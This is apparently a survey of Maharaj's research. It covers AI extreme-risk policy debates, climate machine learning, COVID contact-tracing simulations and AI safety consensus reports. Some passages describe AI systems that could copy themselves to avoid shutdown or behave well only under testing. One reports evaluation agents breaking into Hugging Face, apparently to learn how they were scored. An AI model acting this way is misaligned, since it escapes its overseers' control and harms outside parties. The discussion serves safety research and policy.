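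Companies were also trying to make AI autonomous. GPT-4 was not built to act independently, but developers had quickly adapted it to browse the web and to design and run chemistry experiments.

An autonomous system may pursue the wrong goal even if its developers mean well. The paper gives the same two reasons as Maharaj's thesis: the reward usually captures only part of what developers want, and the training data never cover every situation.

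People might then be unable to correct the system. It could win their trust, acquire money or copy itself across servers to avoid being shut down. It might also gain power without scheming, because companies and armies that check every decision could lose out to rivals that don't. The authors think the result could include human extinction.

They also argue that safety research is falling behind. Only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and existing tests could reveal a dangerous capability but not reliably rule one out. At each step of the argument, they claim only that something could happen and give no probabilities, so the argument supports preparation better than it supports any particular forecast.

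A common objection is that attention to extreme risks distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Bengio and colleagues answer that "this is not a question of either/or", because present and future harms often have similar mechanisms and solutions. This is convincing for incident reporting and outside audits, which help with both, but less so for restrictions on who may build powerful AI, since these could worsen another present problem, the concentration of power in a few companies.

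In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that unintended goals would lead to catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that its true risk may be zero and that further research could resolve the uncertainty. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable on less important decisions before an organization trusted it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would fail that test. Bengio and colleagues had warned that advanced systems might behave well only while being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals.

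An incident in July 2026 gives some support to each side. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents caused harm outside OpenAI during the kind of testing that should come before they are given any position of trust. But people regained control, and the incident was far from a catastrophe.

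### What the paper asks for

Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want expert government bodies with much more funding. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), a press release about the paper, compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

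Governments also need to know what companies are building. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" recommends whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and a register of the most advanced systems. Outside auditors should be able to inspect and fine-tune a model from the start of its development.

Bengio and colleagues want developers of the most advanced systems to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. The 2020 report had described the same practice in the nuclear and aviation industries. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator can object without first finding a danger. Bengio and colleagues think people who disagree about AI's future could still accept this rule, because less capable systems would be easier to show safe. But the tests available in 2024 could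 not show that a dangerous capability was absent, so a developer relying on them would struggle to make the case for a very capable system.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes holding developers legally liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent, including foreseeable harms from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, it similarly alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

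Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems and, if necessary, halt it. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Until such rules exist, companies should make if-then commitments, which state the safety measures they will take if their systems show particular dangerous capabilities.

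Narayanan and Kapoor argue against licensing. They say that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that malicious actors can ignore a licensing law. A single leak or technical breakthrough could also defeat restrictions, which would leave society dependent on a few companies. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm whatever its source. Their examples in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) are screening synthetic DNA orders and helping hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws in their own systems.

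These points are strongest against licensing as a defence against misuse, which it may only delay by a few months. They are weaker if the danger is that a large, law-abiding company loses control of its own system. Such a company would probably apply for the licence, and its most advanced models may be months ahead of anyone else's. Bengio and colleagues also want more work on resilience, but they expect AI will eventually be able to get around defences designed by people. The disagreement about licensing therefore depends heavily on the earlier disagreement about whether loss of control is a realistic danger.

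### Progress by late 2026

Access for outside evaluators has improved most. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors in November 2026, but it can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

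Previously, evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is one of OpenAI's new assessors and so has a stake in the argument, but the timing of the attack supports both the argument and the 2024 demand for access from the start.

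The new arrangements still fall short of that demand, because Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require access, but the companies are granting it voluntarily. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Six years earlier, Brundage and colleagues had recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund audits.

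The US government has formally rejected licensing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation, the order explicitly rules out being read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. According to an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, the result is a licensing system in practice.

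This outcome should satisfy neither side. Bengio and colleagues wanted requirements tied to known capability milestones, so that developers would know in advance what would trigger them. Kapoor and Narayanan are most wary of interventions that restrict companies before harm occurs and rely on executive power instead of the normal democratic process, though they had been fairly relaxed about voluntary testing before release.

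If-then commitments have proved easy to withdraw. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. According to *The Next Web*, the organizers of a November statement against Anthropic cited this decision as evidence that the company was unsafe. Outsiders could see the change, which fits the 2020 report's aims, but they had no way to hold the company to its promise. Bengio and colleagues had proposed such commitments only as a stopgap until governments finished writing binding rules.

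## Work on climate, epidemics and ecology, with workshops and teaching

Maharaj studied biology before specializing in machine learning, and much of Maharaj's applied work concerns risks that do not come from AI. The Mila profile lists two recent themes: using deep models for policy analysis and risk mitigation, and designing datasets, unit tests and simulations that show how a learning system behaves, ideally before its release. Both themes appear in the COVID-19 work, which used a simulated city to compare public health measures and to test a phone app before anyone had installed it.

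### Climate change

In 2019 many machine learning researchers wanted to work on climate change but did not know where their skills would be useful. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti et al., 2019) is a guide for them, and for companies and governments. Maharaj is one of its 22 authors and among those who researched and wrote individual sections.

The guide divides the subject into 13 areas, from electricity and transport to education and finance. A table matches the problems in each area with nine kinds of method, such as computer vision and time-series analysis, so that a computer vision researcher can find problems like peatland monitoring and a grid engineer can see which methods might help. Labels in the text mark three kinds of strategy: "High Leverage" for bottlenecks that seem especially well suited to machine learning, "Long-term" for work that will bring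 most of its benefits after 2040, and "Uncertain Impact" for ideas that might not reduce emissions or might have harmful side effects.

Forecasting for the power grid is one of the high-leverage problems. Priya Donti, who wrote the electricity section, explains that supply must equal demand at every moment, but clouds and wind keep changing how much solar panels and turbines produce. Operators often cover the difference with coal and gas plants that emit carbon dioxide even while on standby. If an operator expects 100 megawatts of solar power but the forecast could be 20 megawatts too high, the operator needs 20 megawatts in reserve. Halving the forecast error would halve that reserve.

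The most accurate forecast is not always the most useful. If a forecast is too high, the operator may have to start a dirty plant at short notice, whereas one that is too low may only waste some power. A standard accuracy score treats the two errors alike. Donti cites researchers who instead trained a network to minimize the cost of scheduling power plants, and suggests that others could do the same to minimize emissions. In the thesis, Maharaj warns about the same gap between a metric and what people want. Distributional shift also matters, because climate change alters the weather that long-range forecasts depend on.

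Ecology offers one example of climate adaptation, since conservationists need to know which species live where and how quickly they are moving. Rolnick and colleagues suggest using computer vision to identify animals in photographs, and transfer learning to reuse models trained on plentiful data in places where data are scarce. *EcoCast* (2025), by other researchers, forecasts near-term changes in where African species live. Its developers designed the model to keep learning from new data because the climate keeps changing. It substantially outperformed models that stay fixed after training, though the developers still wanted more experts to evaluate its predictions.

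Rolnick and colleagues caution that machine learning is "not a silver bullet", and that societies have had useful climate technologies for years without adopting them widely. Greater efficiency can also increase total consumption, an effect called the Jevons paradox. Self-driving cars, for example, might use less fuel per trip but raise emissions if people travel much more. Rolnick and colleagues therefore recommend policies such as carbon pricing alongside the technology.

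AI also harms the environment. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* describes the growing waste from discarded processors and servers, which can release lead, mercury and cadmium into soil and water. People living near the dumps often have little legal protection. Nobody can subtract these harms from the benefits of a system like EcoCast, because better predictions help the climate or wildlife only if they change someone's decisions. A single application may be worthwhile even if AI as a whole increases emissions, since a solar forecast, for example, needs far less computing power than a large language model.

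### A simulated epidemic

Most contact tracing apps in 2020 were binary. When a user tested positive, the app told everyone whose phone had recently been nearby to quarantine, and it sent nothing to anyone else. But people often pass on the coronavirus before they have symptoms that would prompt them to take a test, and tests miss many early infections.

*COVI-AgentSim* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2020) simulates a city to compare binary contact tracing with a graded alternative. Maharaj is one of four computer scientists who contributed equally to the work.

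The simulator creates a population from Montreal census data and gives each person an age, a medical history, a home and often a workplace. People move around the city and meet others at rates taken from surveys. If an infectious person spends at least 15 minutes within two metres of a susceptible one, the probability of infection is

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

where λ depends on the infected person's viral load and symptoms, the other person's age, the type of place and the length of the meeting. The simulator then draws a course of illness for anyone infected. People with worse symptoms are more likely to seek a test, but the city can carry out only so many, and four days after infection a test misses 67% of cases.

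After calibration, hospital admissions and deaths in the simulation roughly followed those of the first wave in Quebec. Other details fitted less well, including the share of transmission that happened before symptoms, which was 56% in the simulation and 44% in a published estimate. This difference probably favours any method that gives early warnings. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when the team varied the share of people without symptoms from 0% to 100%.

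The graded method uses simple rules. A positive test gives a user the highest risk level, and symptoms give a lower one that depends on how strongly they suggest COVID-19. The app passes the user's risk on to recent contacts and sets theirs one level lower. If several rules apply, the app uses the highest level, but a negative test resets the risk to zero. Users receive one of four recommendations, from normal life to full quarantine.

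A method that kept everyone at home would stop the virus, so the team compared methods at equal numbers of daily contacts. They measured R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below. For each method, they found the number of contacts at which R was 1, then calculated how much higher R would be with the same number of contacts but no tracing. If 60% of people used the app, R would be 10.7% higher without binary tracing and 17.4% higher without graded tracing. At an R of 1.17, new cases would grow almost fivefold over ten rounds of infection, whereas graded tracing would hold them steady.

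The team also estimated costs and benefits for 3,000 people over 90 days, compared with no tracing:

| | Binary tracing | Graded tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years of life saved | 10.0 | 58.1 |
| Value of lost working time | $223,000 | $755,000 |
| Cost per healthy year saved | $22,300 | $13,000 |

Graded tracing clearly saved more years of healthy life than binary tracing, but it also sent more people into quarantine. The comparison of cost per healthy year saved is much less certain, because the standard error for binary tracing was $15,500, more than two-thirds of the estimate.

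Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how people respond to intermediate recommendations. They assumed that each step down from their second-strictest level halved the reduction in contacts. Graded tracing depends heavily on this assumption because, unlike binary tracing, it uses the intermediate levels. They also assumed that phones could measure distance reliably by Bluetooth and that the app was always running.

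### Proactive contact tracing

Bengio, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing*, replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network. Maharaj is one of five equal first authors. The app would work as follows:

1. Every six hours it gathers the information on the phone, including symptoms, test results, any medical history the user has chosen to enter, and messages from the phones of recent contacts.
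2. The network estimates how infectious the user was on each of the last 14 days.
3. The estimate for today determines the recommendation.
4. If the estimate for an earlier day has changed, the app sends the new one to the phones that were nearby on that day, and those phones update their own estimates.

Suppose two colleagues have lunch on Monday, and one of them reports a fever in the app on Wednesday. A binary app would warn the other only after a positive test, which might take several more days. The proactive app can raise its estimate of how infectious the feverish colleague was on Monday and warn the other on Wednesday evening.

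Each message contains only one of 16 risk levels and no name, and no central database records who met whom. This privacy makes prediction harder because a phone that receives ten messages cannot determine for certain whether they came from ten strangers or one housemate, and ten strangers would be a greater risk. The app therefore groups messages by risk level and time of arrival to avoid overestimating the risk.

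The team trained the network on simulated epidemics, because only a simulator can supply the true infectiousness of every person on every day. They randomly varied the simulator's settings across 240 runs so that the network would not depend on one version of the simulated city.

They also had to deal with auto-induced distributional shift, for which they cite the hidden-incentives paper. An app that gives good warnings changes whom people meet and therefore the data it receives. The team first trained the network on runs in which a noisy version of the true infectiousness guided people's behaviour. They then let the trained network guide behaviour in new runs, trained it further on the results and repeated the process. This shift is desirable, as with a collision warning, but the network still has to predict well in the conditions it creates.

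At 60% adoption, two versions of the network lowered R by 31% and 25% relative to no tracing, compared with 12% for binary tracing. They also recommended quarantine for far fewer healthy people. These figures probably overstate the networks' performance, because the networks were trained on data from the same simulator used to evaluate them. Binary tracing was not trained this way, so its results would suffer less if the simulator were wrong about people's behaviour.

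The later journal paper, *Proactive Contact Tracing* (2023), presents a version with rules that people can read. In its simulations, this version reduced both illness and lost working time compared with binary tracing, whereas the graded rules of 2020 had increased lost working time. *Network-based proactive contact tracing*, by other researchers, points out that public health bodies can audit such rules. A neural network would be harder to audit, even if it predicted better.

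### Why the COVI app was not deployed

The simulations were part of a project to build a real app for Canada. *COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020), which Maharaj also co-authored, describes the app's design and safeguards. An independent nonprofit would manage any data that users volunteered, and the team planned to dissolve the nonprofit and delete the data when the pandemic ended. The app would not show users their risk as a number, because they might react to it in unhelpful ways.

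The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) praised the team's analysis of risks but questioned its assumptions about how people would use the app and how useful it would be. The institute also discussed whether the design sufficiently considered diversity, and saw unanswered questions about transparency, accountability and security.

In July 2020 the COVI team added a note to its white paper that the Canadian government had declined to endorse COVI and would promote a different app. The note gives no reason for the government's decision. The team chose not to release COVI to the public because it wanted to avoid dividing users between two apps. It planned to publish the code and models instead.

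The simulator's logic supports that choice. A tracing app records a meeting only if both people use it, so its coverage grows with the square of its share of the population. If users are spread evenly, an app with 60% of the population covers 36% of meetings. Two incompatible apps with 30% each would cover 9% each, or 18% together. But the decision meant that nobody could check the predictions against real users, and all the evidence for COVI's methods still comes from simulations.

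### Ecology and preparing for AI disasters

Maharaj's research group at Mila is called ERRATA, for Ecological Risk and Responsible AI: Theory and Practice. The name also refers to learning from mistakes. According to Maharaj's MUTEK biography, the research covers biodiversity, climate change, epidemiology and "anticolonial AI". Maharaj is also a member of Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research programme on AI.

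According to the biography, Maharaj is increasingly interested in bringing traditional ecological knowledge into models, with the participation of the people who hold it. A community that has fished a river for generations may know about changes that no dataset records. Involving its members in building a model would also give them a say in what the model is for. So far this is more a stated interest than a body of results. The two publications listed for 2025 and 2026 are large collaborative reports on AI safety research.

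Some slightly earlier papers on the Mila profile examine how machine learning researchers document their data. Maharaj and co-authors assessed 60 datasets from a leading conference against standards from librarianship and archives, and found that dataset creators needed to say more about environmental footprint, ethics and data management.

Maharaj's ecological background has also shaped a proposal about AI itself. In a short talk, *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj (2025) argues that the field should now expect AI disasters and prepare for them. In 2016 Maharaj might have thought they were all avoidable, but now calls that view "charmingly naive". Some people in AI safety almost hope for a disaster that would make the public take the risks seriously. Maharaj doubts that a disaster would have that effect, given how the world has responded to climate disasters.

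The proposed preparations include AI-free zones, more diverse decision-makers, warning systems, drills and quarantine protocols. Maharaj argues that off switches will not work in practice without human backups, because the economic cost of shutting the AI down would be too high. A hospital that relied on AI to schedule operations, for example, would hesitate to turn it off if no employee could schedule them by hand.

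Maharaj wants people to take these measures at every scale, from individuals and communities to whole countries, so that one failure does not bring everything down. This protection comes from redundancy, as it does in ecosystems, so Maharaj welcomes a fragmented set of safety measures. The COVI project shows a limit to this idea, because contact tracing works best when everyone uses the same system. Redundancy suits backups and local supplies better than it suits networks whose value depends on the number of users.

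Maharaj also argues that safety measures should themselves carry little risk. Research on alignment or robustness can make AI systems more capable, and bad actors can use the results of evaluations to improve their own systems. This view is more sceptical of technical safety work than the 2024 paper on extreme risks, which called for much more of it. Maharaj's alternatives seem less likely to speed up AI development, but the talk offers no evidence of how much they would reduce the harm from a disaster, or of what people in an AI-free zone would lose.

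### Workshops, courses and the Singapore reports

Maharaj organized "Climate Change: How Can AI Help?", a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019, with David Rolnick, Alexandre Lacoste, Jennifer Chayes and Yoshua Bengio. According to the ICML (2019) programme, one team reported that its ordering system had cut food waste by up to 50% in a trial with an American supermarket chain. Another presented a system that detects and identifies wildlife in a restored wetland. One speaker warned that many projects seem promising but fail in practice, because a published algorithm has no effect on emissions until someone in the energy system uses it.

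Maharaj is also a founding member of Climate Change AI, which, according to an Elevate festival speaker profile, promotes work that combines machine learning and climate research.

HEC Montréal lists two courses for Maharaj, both on safety and accountability: Trustworthy Machine Learning in winter 2025 and Responsible AI in winter 2026.

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met at the Singapore Conference on AI to agree on priorities for safety research. Maharaj was on the eight-person committee that drafted the text they discussed. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The report covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies research that rivals could benefit from sharing, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.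 Song, Xue and colleagues leave out policy research, and they stress that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

The second meeting, in May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), with Maharaj on the steering committee. The main change is that societal resilience, a subsection in 2025, is now a fourth area. The paper explains that growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention is not enough. Maharaj took a similar position in the disaster talk, but with more than 100 contributors it is impossible to say whose influence led to the change. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving them no more access than they need and making sure people can interrupt them.

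According to the 2026 paper, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers also need stronger incentives and more accountability to use them.
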